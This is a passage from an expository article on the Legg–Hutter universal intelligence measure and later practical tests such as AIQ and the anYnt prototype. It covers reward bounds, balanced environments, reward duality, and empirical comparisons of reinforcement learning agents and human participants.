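Υ also discounts later rewards less steeply than the halving examples suggest, because it includes the same game with many different reward schedules. For agents that play the same way under all of them, the combined discount is roughly 2^(-K(k)), as calculated earlier. Apart from a constant factor, this falls no faster than the third schedule in the table, which leaves 15% of the reward after 20 guesses. The constant depends on the reference machine, so the share left for slow learners could be much smaller or larger than 15%.

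### Fast learning as part of intelligence

Legg and Hutter meant to favour agents that learn quickly. They ask whether a young child, who adapts readily but lacks knowledge and experience, is as intelligent as an adult, and they treat this as a question of time scale. In their view, intelligence means learning as quickly as the problem allows, and they decide how the measure should treat early and late reward on the same basis. Hibbard also acknowledges that counting reward from the first cycle favours fast learners, and that speed of learning is part of intelligence.

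The defence works well for simple problems. An agent can discover the alternation game's rule in a few cycles, so rewards that keep halving distinguish agents that find it at once from those that take ten tries. Υ also gives most of its weight to simple environments.

Halving the reward each cycle works less well when a problem takes longer to learn. If a rule takes at least 20 cycles to work out, an agent that needs exactly 20 has learnt it as quickly as possible. That agent can then earn at most a millionth of the total reward from what it has learnt, and an agent that needs 200 cycles can earn even less, so the difference between them is negligible. Under the 1/k² schedule, the faster agent could still earn 3% of the total and the slower one 0.3%. By Legg and Hutter's own definition, the schedule should therefore suit the difficulty of the problem. Their bound allows such a schedule for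 every problem but doesn't give it any extra weight.

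## What did later tests put in place of the bound?

Hernández-Orallo and Dowe dropped the bound from their 2010 test. In their design, each reward can be anything from −1 to 1, the examiner runs each environment for a limited number of cycles, and the agent's score is its average reward per cycle. This average stays between −1 and 1, so the total needs no limit. Alexander and Hutter later allowed negative rewards too, but they kept Υ as an infinite sum and bounded the expected total reward in each environment from below as well as from above.

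### A finite sample

No examiner can run an endless test in infinitely many environments, so Hernández-Orallo and Dowe sample a finite number of them and stop each one after a fixed number of cycles. As with a fixed lifetime, each environment then has a best policy, and agents have no reason to put off claiming a reward forever.

But the examiner then has to choose the number of cycles, and that choice can determine which of two agents scores higher, as it did for the quick earner and the slow explorer.

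A limit on cycles doesn't limit how long the test takes, because a short program may compute for years before it answers a single action. Hernández-Orallo and Dowe therefore replace K with a measure that also counts response time:

**Ktmax(μ) = the smallest value of (program length + log of slowest response time), over all programs for μ**

The response time is the number of computing steps between an action and the environment's response, and only the first n cycles count. A 30-bit program whose slowest response takes about 1,000 steps counts as 40 bits, and one whose slowest response takes about a million steps counts as 50. The limit n makes the measure computable, unlike K. Without it, an environment that checked in each cycle i whether i was prime would have infinite complexity, since its response time would grow without bound.

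Ktmax does nothing about delayed reward. A counter that withholds reward for 4,000 cycles can answer every action almost at once.

Drawing environments by their weights would keep bringing up the same simple ones. Hernández-Orallo and Dowe estimate that the 256 environments of at most 8 bits carry 99.6% of the weight in Υ. Their recommended version of the test never repeats an environment, and it adapts to the agent. It starts with the simplest environments and gives the agent a microsecond in the first. Each session lasts 50% longer than the one before, so after 35 environments and about three seconds of testing, the agent gets more than a second in each. An average reward of 1 raises the complexity of the next environment by 50%, and an average of −1 halves it.

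The final score is the plain average over all the environments used, so reaching complex ones doesn't in itself raise it. A person who needs a second to act will score 0 in the first 35 or so environments, and those zeros count toward the average. Hernández-Orallo and Dowe offer a version that counts cycles instead of seconds for examiners who don't want to measure speed.

Hibbard objects that a measure with finitely many environments can't separate agents above some level. Two agents that perform perfectly in every sampled environment will tie, even if one would do better in an environment outside the sample. Every exam has such a ceiling, and running the adaptive version for longer can raise it. But Hernández-Orallo and Dowe also hold that a well-founded test provides a definition of intelligence, where a ceiling is harder to accept.

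### Actions that matter

Many simple environments give the same rewards whatever the agent does, so running them wastes the examiner's time. The reward-sensitive condition excludes them by requiring that an agent can always affect its reward total within the next n actions. A small n, such as 10, also excludes environments where the agent must wait a long time before it can affect that total.

Legg's thesis had described a stricter property, ergodicity, under which the agent can always get back to any observation. Hernández-Orallo and Dowe decided not to require it, because real environments often give no second chance and because they expect agents that always get one to become greedier and less reflective. A reward-sensitive environment may contain a door that locks permanently behind the agent, as long as the agent's actions still affect its reward on the other side.

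Dropping the bound also lets testers require that the agent's actions make at least a minimum difference to its total reward. No reward-bounded environment could meet this requirement forever. Hernández-Orallo and Dowe suggest that the minimum could be, for example, the gap between the largest and smallest possible reward, which is 2 on a scale from −1 to 1.

Hernández-Orallo and Dowe say they will typically choose a small n, but for the finite test they call setting n equal to the session length a good choice. A session of 1,000 cycles could then give no reward until close to its end.

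A small n guarantees that a difference is possible, but an agent may still be unlikely to encounter it. With n = 20, an environment could make its rewards depend on a single secret sequence, like the one that hid a breach of the bound earlier, and few agents would find that sequence during a test.

### Balanced environments and average reward

Hernández-Orallo and Dowe use balanced environments, in which rewards lie between −1 and 1 and a random agent's expected total reward is 0, so that random agents don't gain just by acting more often. Negative rewards also discourage rash play, because an agent can lose what it has already earned.

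Their example adds a second ball to the three-button game. In each cycle, a white ball and a black ball lie in two of three cells, and a robot presses one of three buttons. It earns 1 if the button matches the white ball's cell, −1 if it matches the black ball's, and 0 if it matches the empty cell. The environment picks one of four arrangements at random:

| Cells 1, 2 and 3 | Button 1 | Button 2 | Button 3 |
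|---|---|---|---|
| empty, white, black | 0 | 1 | −1 |
| empty, black, white | 0 | −1 | 1 |
| white, empty, black | 1 | 0 | −1 |
| white, black, empty | 1 | −1 | 0 |
| Average | 1/2 | −1/4 | −1/4 |

The last row gives the expected scores of three robots that each press a single button forever. Each of the other rows adds up to 0, so a robot that presses at random has an expected score of 0 in every cycle. A robot that looks for the white ball and presses its button averages 1.

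The robot that always presses button 1 does well without looking, because the environment never puts the black ball in cell 1. If all six arrangements occurred equally often, each robot that always presses the same button would average 0.

Negative rewards needn't involve punishment. In this game the robot's −1, 0 and 1 correspond to no banana, one banana and two.

Averaging rewards instead of totalling them removes the score's remaining dependence on the number of cycles, at least for a random agent. A random agent's expected score is 0 whether it makes ten presses or ten thousand, although luck affects short tests more. After 100 presses of the two-ball game, its average is typically within about 0.08 of 0. Under Legg and Hutter's bound, every agent's average would tend to 0 as the test got longer.

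An average also counts every cycle equally, so the first actions no longer determine the score. The learner from the earlier example guesses 20 answers and then gets every one right. If each correct answer earns 1 and each wrong one −1, its expected average over 1,000 questions is 0.98, compared with 0 for an agent that always guesses.

The balanced condition has two versions. Hernández-Orallo and Dowe require the random agent's expected total to be 0 in the limit. Hernández-Orallo's stricter version requires it to be 0 at every moment, for a random agent acting at any constant rate. The two-ball game meets both requirements, but some environments meet only the first. For example, an otherwise balanced environment could add a reward of 1 for every agent at the start and take it back after 10,000 cycles. Any shorter test would then give every agent too high a score.

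Balance also depends on how the designer lists the actions. If the two-ball game had a fourth button that did the same thing as button 1, a robot pressing at random would average 1/8.

### What the new conditions exclude

English draughts has positions in which every move loses against a good enough opponent. An agent can't affect the result there, so draughts with an ordinary win-or-lose score isn't reward-sensitive. Hernández-Orallo and Dowe suggest also scoring how an agent loses, so that losing in 45 moves is better than losing in 25. This changes the task a little, since an agent now has a reason to prolong a lost game.

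They see the same difficulty in the 90 games then available for a general game-playing competition, where a program receives the rules of an unfamiliar game and must play it. Many of these games have dead ends, and random players don't typically score 0. An examiner would have to run random players through each game repeatedly, adjust the scores and check for dead ends.

The condition excludes fatal mistakes for the same reason it excludes lost positions. In Legg and Hutter's game of twenty 10-dollar notes, a player who says "Yes" in the 13th round gets shot, and no later action can change the player's reward. The condition allows choices with lasting bad consequences but not fatal ones, although avoiding fatal choices is surely part of intelligence.

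A cap on n also excludes tasks in which an agent's choices affect its rewards only after more than the permitted number of cycles. The environment that gives no reward for 1,000 cycles and then rewards agents that chose "plant" fails the condition for any n below 1,000. Legg and Hutter's objection to fixed horizons also applies to this cap.

But the condition limits how long an agent's actions can go without affecting its rewards more than it limits how far ahead the agent must plan. A designer could add a reward of 0.001 for some simple action in every cycle and leave the large reward for planting in place. The environment would then be reward-sensitive with n = 1, but an agent would still have to look 1,000 cycles ahead to do well. The length of the session limits planning more firmly, because rewards after it ends don't count.

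### Stopping while ahead

Hernández-Orallo wanted to compare agents of any speed, but a test with a fixed number of cycles might last milliseconds for one agent and years for another. In his design, the examiner sets a time limit that the agent doesn't know, and the agent decides when to act. An agent with a good average reward can then protect it by stopping.

Suppose a balanced environment gives 1 or −1 with equal probability after every action. A fast agent acts at random until its average is positive and then stops. Half the time its first reward is 1, and it stops with a perfect average. Otherwise it has to make up the loss first:

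| Actions before stopping | Probability | Average reward |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1/2 | 1 |
| 3 | 1/8 | 1/3 |
| 5 | 1/16 | 1/5 |
| 7 | 5/128 | 1/7 |

These four cases alone contribute 0.56 to the expected average. *Estimating π with a Coin* (Propp, 2026) uses the series for the arcsine to prove that if someone tosses a fair coin until heads first outnumber tails, the expected proportion of heads is π/4. With heads worth 1 and tails worth −1, the exact expected average reward is therefore 2 × π/4 − 1, which is about 0.571.

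A cleverer rule gains only a little more. In the Chow-Robbins game, a player tosses a coin, stops at any time and receives the proportion of heads so far. Häggström and Wästlund (2012), in *Rigorous computer analysis of the Chow-Robbins game*, calculated the value of the best strategy as about 0.79295. Under this strategy, the player sometimes continues while ahead, such as with two heads and one tail, but stops with five heads and three tails. With rewards of 1 and −1, the strategy's value becomes about 0.586. Hernández-Orallo gives 0.58 because he starts from the rounded figure of 0.79.

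An agent that chose correctly three times in four and never stopped would average only 0.5. The random agent beats it without learning anything, and averaging over many such environments wouldn't help, because the trick works in each of them. The trick also doesn't take long. After 1,000 actions, the chance that the random agent has never been ahead is about 2.5%.

The balanced condition doesn't discourage agents from stopping, because it fixes the expected score only for random agents that keep acting at a constant rate. Averaging introduced this problem. Under the old bound, the score was a total of non-negative rewards, so an agent that stopped could only miss further reward.

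### A shrinking history

Hernández-Orallo's correction leaves out more and more of an agent's latest rewards the longer it waits. The examiner averages only the first n* rewards, where

**n* = (actions completed) × (time of the last action) / (total time), rounded down**

Suppose an agent completes 100 actions in 30 seconds and then stops. After 60 seconds the examiner counts its first 50 rewards, and after 300 seconds its first 10. After 3,000 seconds nothing is left to count, and the score is 0.

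The correction defeats the simplest trick, which is to stop acting as soon as the average reward is positive. Such an agent's average was never positive before its last reward. As soon as any time passes after the last action, n* falls by at least one, which excludes that reward and leaves an average of 0 or less.

Hernández-Orallo proves that if an agent in a balanced environment doesn't know the time limit and eventually stops acting, it cannot keep a positive score as the total time goes to infinity. He also proves that the score of a random agent that acts at a constant rate tends to 0, whatever stopping rule it adds.

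Both theorems concern the limit, so they don't guarantee a fair score in a test of a given length. If the agent with 100 actions had earned 1 every time, it would keep a perfect average for 50 minutes after it stopped. If its first 50 rewards had averaged 0 and its last 50 had averaged 1, its score would fall from 0.5 to 0 within half a minute. When an agent stops after learning slowly, its score therefore drops much sooner than if it had done well from the start.

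The theorems also do not cover agents that slow down without stopping. Hernández-Orallo shows that an agent should delay its next action while its current score exceeds the score it can expect after acting, so good timing can still raise a score. He proves that no single timing policy is best in every balanced environment, but one could still work in most of the environments an examiner would use. He accepts timing as part of the behaviour a test has to measure.

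The correction can also penalise an agent that is slow because it is thinking. If each action takes as long as all the earlier ones together, then just before the agent acts again, up to half of its history doesn't count. Hernández-Orallo acknowledges that, on problems whose difficulty grows this fast, an agent that gives quick, approximate answers could score higher.

On his list of twelve questions about ways to add up rewards, the corrected average in balanced environments gets eleven favourable answers, the plain average in the same environments gets ten, and the reward-bounded total gets five. He chose the questions with timed tests in mind, so the list favours measures built for such tests. None of the questions is about whether a measure can reward patience beyond the end of the session.

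### A bound on both sides

Alexander and Hutter, who weren't designing a test, keep the universal weights and sum over every well-behaved environment. An agent's value in each environment lies between −1 and 1, so its weighted score does too.

The two-ball game doesn't qualify, because a robot that always pressed the white ball's button would earn an infinite total reward. To qualify, the game would need rewards that shrink or stop, which would again give the early presses most of the weight.

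Alexander and Hutter's main result concerns swapping rewards and punishments. The dual of an environment gives the same observations but reverses the sign of every reward. The dual of an agent behaves as the original would if every reward it received had the opposite sign. When the dual agent interacts with the dual environment, actions and observations have the same probabilities as with the original agent and environment, and only the signs of the rewards differ. The dual agent's value in the dual environment is therefore the negative of the original agent's value in the original environment.

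Extending this from single environments to Υ requires each environment to have the same weight as its dual. Alexander and Hutter call a reference machine symmetric if every computable environment has the same complexity K as its dual, and show how to build one from any prefix machine. Every program on the new machine starts with an extra bit, POS or NEG. After POS, the machine runs the rest of the program as the old machine would. After NEG, it reverses the rewards in the history before passing it to the program, and reverses the reward in the program's output. Changing the first bit turns a program for any environment into an equally long program for its dual.

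The construction also needs a suitable way of encoding histories as bits. No code may be the ending of another, because the machine has to recognise where the history begins before it can reverse the rewards. On a symmetric machine, every agent π and its dual π̄ then satisfy

**Υ(π̄) = −Υ(π)**

An agent that ignores its rewards behaves the same whatever their signs, so it is its own dual. Its score must equal its own negative, so the score is 0. Random agents and agents that repeat one action forever therefore score 0. So does a brilliant chess program that always tries to win without looking at its reward, since for every environment that rewards winning there is an equally weighted one that rewards losing.

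Hernández-Orallo and Dowe's design also gives the random agent a score of 0, but it requires each environment to be balanced by itself. Alexander and Hutter can include an environment that gives every agent a reward of 1, because its dual gives every agent a reward of −1. The robot that always presses button 1 averages 1/2 in the balanced two-ball game, whereas the symmetric measure cancels that kind of luck across pairs of environments.

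Without a symmetric machine, the cancellation can fail completely. If a very short program defines an environment that gives every agent a total reward of 1, and the dual environment requires a much longer program, the first environment can dominate the sum and make every score positive.

Leike and Hutter had noted a similar symmetry for discounted rewards between 0 and 1. Replacing each reward r with 1 − r turns an agent that minimises reward into one that maximises it, so scoring very low is as hard as scoring very high. On their scale, a symmetric choice of weights would put the random agent at 1/2. The replacement wouldn't work under Legg and Hutter's bound, because an environment that gives no reward would then give a reward of 1 in every cycle, and the total would exceed the bound.

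It is unclear whether an agent that earns a negative score by reliably collecting punishments is unintelligent. Alexander and Hutter compare such an agent to a student who gets every answer wrong on a true-or-false test, which takes as much knowledge as getting every answer right. They regard Υ and its absolute value as equally valid. Υ measures performance, and the absolute value measures how consistently an agent pushes its reward to either extreme.

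They also give an informal argument for why a measure should be symmetric. Suppose an agent and its dual never have the same score unless both score 0. Take an agent that tosses a coin at the start and plays as π on heads and as π̄ on tails. It is its own dual, so it must score 0. Its score is also the average of the scores of π and π̄, so one must be the negative of the other. *Universal Agent Mixtures and the Geometry of Intelligence* later defined such mixed agents rigorously and proved that a weak and a strong form of the symmetry are equivalent.

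The two-sided bound still does not restrict when rewards arrive, and on some symmetric machines this makes even the sign of a score uncomputable. Alexander and Hutter describe an environment that gives a reward of 0.01 and then waits for the agent to submit a program. If the agent submits one, the environment gives −0.51, then gives rewards of 0 while the program runs, and gives 1 if it finishes. The total is 0.5 if the program finishes and −0.5 if it runs forever.

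Suppose this environment and its dual carry nearly all the weight, and an agent submits a particular program only if the agent's first reward is positive. The agent's score is then positive if the program finishes and negative if it doesn't, and no general procedure can determine which. Alexander and Hutter leave open whether there is a symmetric machine for which a procedure could find the sign of every agent's score.

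## What happened when such tests were run?

Two groups ran working tests in 2011. Shane Legg and Joel Veness approximated Υ by placing agents in thousands of randomly generated programs. A team led from Valencia built a prototype of Hernández-Orallo and Dowe's test and gave it to both people and a learning program. Both groups replaced the bound on total reward with a limit on reward per cycle and a fixed number of cycles, and scored agents by their average reward.

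### Drawing environments at random

In *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*, Legg and Veness call their score the Algorithmic Intelligence Quotient (AIQ). They avoid computing Kolmogorov complexity (K) by generating random bits until the bits form a complete program. Short programs come up more often, so the weights don't have to be calculated. Every program that produces an environment adds to that environment's weight, not only the shortest one.

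Sampling saves a lot of computation. For the C-test, an older test based on continuing sequences, finding the complexity of one 15-symbol program meant running more than 2 trillion programs. The drawback is that the examiner learns only the length of one program for an environment, not the environment's complexity.

The reference machine runs BF, a programming language with eight symbols. A BF program moves along a tape of cells, adds or subtracts 1, repeats loops, reads input and writes output. Legg and Veness added an instruction that writes a random symbol. In each cycle, the test runs the program with the agent's latest and earlier actions as input. The first symbol the program writes is the reward, rescaled to between −100 and 100, and the next is the observation.

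The main experiments used five symbols, 0 to 4. The program ",+.#" reads the agent's action, adds 1, writes the result as the reward and ends. Action 3 produces a 4, the highest reward, so choosing it every time earns an average of 100. Action 4 wraps round to 0 and earns −100.

An extra bit at the start of each program determines whether the test reverses the sign of every reward. In the reversed version of this example, action 4 is best. The test runs each program both ways, so a random agent's expected score is 0. Alexander and Hutter built their symmetric reference machine around a similar bit ten years later.

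Legg and Veness dropped the bound on total reward because nobody can check whether a randomly drawn program satisfies it. They limited computing time to 1,000 steps per cycle, and about 90% of programs stayed within that limit.

### How the agents ranked

Legg and Veness tested six agents:

- Random chooses every action at random.
- Freq tracks the average reward of each action, ignores observations and usually picks the action with the highest average.
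- Q(0) uses Q-learning, a standard algorithm that estimates how much reward each action will bring in each situation.
- Q(λ) also passes credit for a reward back to earlier actions.
- HLQ(λ) is similar but adjusts its own learning rate.
- MC-AIXI approximates AIXI by learning a model of the environment and simulating possible futures.

Legg and Veness ran 10,000 sampled programs per test for every agent except MC-AIXI, which needed far more computing time. In trials of 100,000 cycles, the agents ranked in the order listed, from Random at the lowest to MC-AIXI at the highest, as Legg and Veness had expected.

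Shorter trials lowered the scores of all the learning agents. The simpler agents kept their order, but MC-AIXI lost its lead because it learns its more complicated model slowly. Attempts to make it score equally well in short trials failed. Even 100,000 cycles may have been too few for some of the more complicated agents to reach their highest scores.

Legg and Veness also varied how much computing MC-AIXI could do. In trials of 50,000 cycles, simulating more futures consistently raised its score. Letting it use more of its past helped only up to a depth of 8, although wide error bars left this uncertain.

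The agents ranked as expected, which is encouraging but only limited evidence that the test measures intelligence. Most of the agents are successive refinements of reinforcement learning, so the ranking could hardly show whether the test works for very different agents. BF was also the only reference machine the authors tried. They took its success at the first attempt as a hopeful sign that a simple, natural machine would usually behave sensibly.

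### Repeating the test

Ondřej Vadinský, of the University of Economics in Prague, repeated the experiment with newly sampled programs. Vadinský (2016), in *Towards an Artificially Intelligent System*, compared the best score of each agent with the original. A positive number means that the agent did better in the replication:

| Agent | 1,000 cycles | 10,000 cycles | 100,000 cycles |
|---|---|---|---|
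| Freq | −0.1 ± 0.6 | −0.3 ± 0.6 | −1.0 ± 0.7 |
| Q(0) | 0.0 ± 0.6 | −1.2 ± 0.6 | −1.1 ± 0.7 |
| Q(λ) | −0.3 ± 0.6 | −0.9 ± 0.7 | −1.0 ± 0.7 |
| HLQ(λ) | −0.5 ± 0.6 | −0.9 ± 0.6 | −1.1 ± 0.7 |
| MC-AIXI | 3.5 ± 1.8 | −0.1 ± 1.9 | −4.3 ± 1.8 |

The order of the agents stayed the same. The larger differences for MC-AIXI are hard to interpret because Legg and Veness did not report its exact settings.

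The replication did not reproduce one of Legg and Veness's findings, that results were qualitatively similar with 2, 5, 10 and 20 symbols. Instead, more symbols, and therefore more possible actions, lowered the score of every learning agent except Freq and changed the agents' ranking. Vadinský suggests that the agents' settings may have been too finely tuned to the five-symbol version.

*Towards General Evaluation of Intelligent Systems* (Vadinský, 2018) judges the test reliable overall but sensitive to its reference machine and settings. The differences between agents were also small, which may mean the test isn't yet complex enough.

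The replication also provides some evidence about planning. Vadinský ran 840 versions of MC-AIXI with different settings. In trials of 100,000 cycles, the 168 versions that looked only one cycle ahead averaged 39.8, while the 672 that looked two to five cycles ahead averaged 49.5. Whether a version looked more than one cycle ahead explained 43% of the variation in scores. The test therefore rewards some foresight, but these results don't show whether it rewards looking more than five cycles ahead.

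### Environments where actions made no difference

Vadinský then examined the sampled programs themselves. The results appear in the conference proceedings that Iklé, Franz and colleagues (2018) edited under the title *Artificial General Intelligence*. Vadinský searched 200,000 programs from the five-symbol version for patterns of code whose effects were known in advance. The search could miss unusual ways of writing the same thing, so the shares below are estimates:

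| What the program does | Share of programs |
|---|---|
| Always gives a random reward | 17% |
| Always ties the reward to the action in a trivial way | 34% |
| Sometimes ties the reward to the action in a trivial way | 11% |

In about one environment in six, nothing the agent does can affect its expected reward. Every agent's expected score in these environments is 0, so even a perfect agent could not average more than about 83 over the whole sample. Legg and Veness had required every program to contain an instruction that reads the agent's action, but in about 9% of programs that instruction appears only in code that has no effect. Hernández-Orallo and Dowe's reward-sensitive condition would have excluded environments with purely random rewards.

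The trivial cases include ",+.#", which an agent can solve by trying each action once and repeating the best. The trivial cases and the random rewards together make up about half the sample. This may help explain why Freq, which ignores observations, could compete with more sophisticated agents.

Many programs were also simpler than they looked, because about 74% contained instructions whose results the program immediately overwrote. A long program can still produce a simple environment, even though Legg and Veness had found many programs of 30 symbols incomprehensible.

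Vadinský added filters that removed some of the useless code and cut the share of environments with purely random rewards from 17% to 4%. In trials of 100,000 cycles, the second filter raised the average score by 8.7 points. Most of this gain is expected, because raising the share of environments where an agent can earn anything from 83% to 96% would by itself raise a score of 50 to about 58. Higher scores therefore don't show that the filtered test separates agents better. The share of trivial environments also rose, from 34% to 41%.

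### Late rewards in the AIQ test

A trial of 100,000 cycles can't detect anything an agent gains later. The limit on each reward can also make gains within the trial too small to detect. If an agent must prepare for 50,000 cycles to earn a single reward of 100, that reward adds only 0.001 to its average over 100,000 cycles, far less than the uncertainty in the scores above. Under Legg and Hutter's bound, an environment could put its entire total of 1 into that single reward, and a patient agent would have a value of 1.

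A lasting benefit raises the average more. If the preparation instead brought a reward of 100 in every cycle from then on, it would add 50 to the average, or 10 if the benefit began after 90,000 cycles. The test can therefore reward long preparation, but only when the benefit lasts and begins well before the end. Legg and Hutter's bound favours environments where the benefit is a single large reward, because it allows one at any time but does not allow large rewards forever.

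Legg and Veness tried geometric discounting as well and found results consistent with those of shorter undiscounted trials.

### The anYnt prototype

According to its *Anytime Universal Intelligence* page, the anYnt project ran from September 2009 to December 2011, and its long-term aim was to measure apes, humans and machines on one scale. José Hernández-Orallo, David Dowe and their colleagues used Λ (lambda), a class of environments that Hernández-Orallo had designed to be balanced and reward-sensitive.

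Each environment in the class is a set of cells connected by arrows. An action moves the agent along an arrow or leaves it where it is. Two other characters, Good and Evil, move through the same space. Good leaves positive rewards in the cells it visits and Evil leaves negative ones, all between −1 and 1. Both characters behave in the same way, so a random agent's expected average reward is 0. The agent can get from any cell to any other, so it can't get permanently stuck in a good or bad region.

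In the full design, Good and Evil could run any program and react to the agent. In the prototype, they repeated a fixed sequence of actions, such as 203210200. The prototype used at most nine cells and let the agent see all of them, but the agent still had to work out which character was Good.

The experiment by Insa-Cabrera, Dowe and Hernández-Orallo (2011), in *Evaluating a reinforcement learning algorithm with a general intelligence test*, compared Q-learning with three simple agents. One moved at random, and one followed Good whenever Good was in a neighbouring cell. The third, the oracle, was told where Good would be in the next step. After 10,000 steps in one eight-cell environment, their average rewards were:

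| Agent | Average reward |
|---|---|
| Random | about 0 |
| Follower | about 0.5 |
| Q-learning | about 0.625 |
| Oracle | about 0.83 |

Q-learning overtook the follower only after a slow start. Insa-Cabrera and colleagues found the same general trend in 100 environments with three cells and 100 with nine, and Q-learning took longer to improve in the larger ones. They estimated complexity by compressing a description of each environment. Q-learning's scores fell as complexity rose, while those of the other three agents barely changed, which makes sense because only Q-learning had to learn the pattern.

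The test environments seem to have required little long-term planning. The researchers tried 400 combinations of learning rate and discount factor for Q-learning and kept the best, which had a discount factor of 0.35. At that setting, a reward three steps further away counts for only about 4% as much, so the best version of Q-learning for this test largely ignored the distant future.

### Twenty people and Q-learning

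In *Comparing humans and AI agents*, Insa-Cabrera, Dowe and colleagues (2011) gave a shorter version to 20 doctoral students, researchers and teaching staff from a university department, aged between 20 and 50. Each person completed seven environments, with three to nine cells. The smallest lasted 20 steps and the largest 80, for a total of 350 steps, or roughly 20 minutes. Insa-Cabrera and colleagues then ran Q-learning on the same 20 tests.

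People saw coloured squares and abstract symbols, and arrows showed whether a reward was positive or negative. The researchers avoided pictures with an obvious meaning, such as a skull for Evil, because these would have given people an advantage.

People earned an average reward of 0.237 and Q-learning earned 0.259, a difference that was not statistically significant (P = 0.506). A 95% confidence interval for the true difference, calculated from the published statistics, runs from about 0.05 in favour of people to about 0.09 in favour of Q-learning. The sample was small, but the interval is narrow enough to rule out a large human advantage on this version of the test.

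People and Q-learning both did worse in more complex environments. The correlation between complexity and reward was −0.257 for people and −0.444 for Q-learning. One possible reason for the weaker human correlation is that people could carry experience from one environment to the next, while Q-learning started afresh each time.

Insa-Cabrera and colleagues wrote that the test was probably not general enough. They did not consider Q-learning very intelligent or conclude that it was as intelligent as the participants. Good and Evil never reacted to anyone, and the researchers had tuned Q-learning to this kind of environment. More steps might not have favored the participants, because Q-learning needs many interactions to learn and the participants found some of the patterns in the most complex environments very difficult.

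Legg and Veness offered a similar explanation, suspecting that the environments had a simple random structure that suits algorithms better than people. They also objected that small spaces with randomly generated connections were very different from the environments in Υ.

In the master's thesis *Análisis de primeros prototipos de tests de inteligencia universales*, Insa Cabrera (2011) set out to check whether a standard algorithm would get coherent results and whether the measured gap between humans and machines would match the real difference in intelligence. The prototype did well on the first check but failed the second. However, the second check assumes that researchers already know the real difference. Legg and Veness made a similar assumption when they treated an expected ranking as a sign of success. Such checks can expose a bad test, but they make it hard for a good test to overturn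 a mistaken belief about which agent is more intelligent.

The prototype was even worse than the AIQ test at detecting late rewards. Its longest session ended after 80 steps, and one extra reward of 1 in that session raised the average by only 0.0125. The environments also gave the agent little reason to wait. Good and Evil followed their sequences whatever the agent did, so the agent's choices affected its future only by changing its position. The test can't show whether people plan further ahead than Q-learning, one difference an intelligence test might be expected to find.

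### Later tests

The Valencia group next tested reinforcement learning algorithms in environments where several learning agents cooperated or competed (Insa-Cabrera, Benacloch-Ayuso and Hernández-Orallo, 2012, *On the influence of intelligence in (social) intelligence testing environments*). Unlike the prototype's Good and Evil, other learning agents adapt, which can make an environment more demanding. An agent's score also then depends on which other agents take part.

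The AIQ test has remained in use. Vadinský (2018), in *An Overview of Approaches Evaluating Intelligence of Artificial Systems*, judged it the most suitable practical candidate despite its known limitations. In *Towards Evaluating Policy Optimisation Agents Using Algorithmic Intelligence Quotient Test*, Vadinský and Zeman (2024) used the filtered version to compare Q-learning with Vanilla Policy Gradient and Proximal Policy Optimisation, two deep reinforcement learning methods that train neural networks to choose actions.

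Q-learning, Vanilla Policy Gradient and Proximal Policy Optimisation reached similar maximum scores when given enough training time. With little training, their scores differed widely. The two newer methods started lower than Q-learning, and Proximal Policy Optimisation improved faster than Vanilla Policy Gradient. The measured gap between the agents therefore depended on trial length. The similar maximum scores could mean that the agents are equally capable in these environments, or that too few of the environments are hard enough to separate them.

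*SuperARC*, by Hernández-Espinosa, Ozelim and colleagues, applies the underlying theory to frontier AI models without using rewards to set the task. It tests how well models compress and predict data as problems become more complex, which removes the need to bound rewards or choose a discount. However, it is open to an objection that Legg and Veness raised against the C-test, that predicting sequences doesn't require an agent to explore.

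## Is it reasonable to demand a bound, and what could replace it?

The designer of a test game can limit its total reward to 1. But an agent's environment may also be the universe it lives in, and it seems unreasonable to expect rewards there to stay within such a limit. Legg and Hutter list this among the common criticisms of their measure. *Modifying Universal Intelligence Measure*, a post on the discussion site LessWrong, calls the bound "a constraint that does not reflect reality" and possibly an infinitely important one. If an agent values every good day equally and could have endlessly many, its total reward has no limit, so how well it does in its own world doesn't count toward its score.

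### A separate goal system

Legg and Hutter reply that reward is an interpretation of the world's state, not a physical feature of the world. A hot stove is part of the universe, for example, but the pain of touching it arises inside the person. This suggests that reward might belong in the agent. They reject that option because an agent in control of its own reward could give itself the maximum all the time, and they suggest that the human equivalent might be taking drugs.

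Legg and Hutter concede that it would be more accurate to split the setup into three parts, with a goal system standing apart from both agent and environment. The goal system would read the environment's state and hand out rewards accordingly. The bound would then restrict only the goal system. They include the goal system in the environment because this is simpler and sufficient for their purposes.

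Combining the world and the goal system into one environment makes little mathematical difference. A program for a world and a program for a goal system, joined by a few fixed instructions, form an ordinary environment. Conversely, any environment can be split into a world that produces signals and a goal system that picks out one of them as the reward. So the shortest descriptions in the two frameworks differ by at most a fixed number of bits.

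The objection applies to the measure as a definition, which is supposed to cover agents in the real world. It doesn't affect the measure's use as a test, because an examiner designs the rewards. The reply answers the complaint about physics, since any computable world can be paired with a bounded goal system, but it doesn't show that every reasonable goal is bounded.

Suppose a goal system gives a farmer 0.001 for each healthy cow each day. The total stays within the bound if the herd dies out after 1,000 cow-days, and exceeds it if the herd lives on. To keep the total within the bound in every world, a designer has to cut off the rewards or shrink them. Legg and Hutter mention geometric or harmonic discounting as a simple way to do this. However, a farmer who hardly cares about cows in the distant future has a different goal from one who cares about every day equally. Reward-bounded environments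 therefore can't represent equal concern for every cycle of an endless life, which is an exception to Legg's claim that they represent every possible temporal preference.

If an agent is known to live for at most L cycles and no reward exceeds 1, dividing every reward by L keeps the total within the bound without changing the agent's goal or the relative importance of early and late rewards. Rescaling does remove differences in stakes between worlds, since perfect success in a short, dull life and in a long, rich one can both have a value of 1. That is reasonable in a measure of ability, because playing chess for a million dollars takes no more skill than playing the same game for one dollar. Similarly, an unbounded environment may be infinitely important to the agent without revealing infinitely more about its intelligence.

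### Replacing rewards with a utility function

The LessWrong post asks how the bound could be removed but doesn't answer the question. As a separate improvement, it suggests restating the measure in terms of utility functions instead of rewards. A utility function over histories gives one number to everything that happens, so there is no sum of rewards to limit. Another approach keeps the rewards but allows different weights for the environments. The main designs compare as follows:

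| Design | Is the score finite? | What sets the time preference? | Can a large benefit come very late? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total reward of at most 1 | Yes | Each environment, with weights from the reference machine | Yes |
| One continuous utility function | Yes, because continuity implies a bound | The designer of the function | Not beyond a fixed horizon |
| Average over many utility functions | Only with a common limit or smaller weights | Each function, with weights from the reference machine | Yes |
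| Freely weighted environments | Yes, if values have a common limit | Each environment, with weights from the designer | Yes, unless the weights exclude it |

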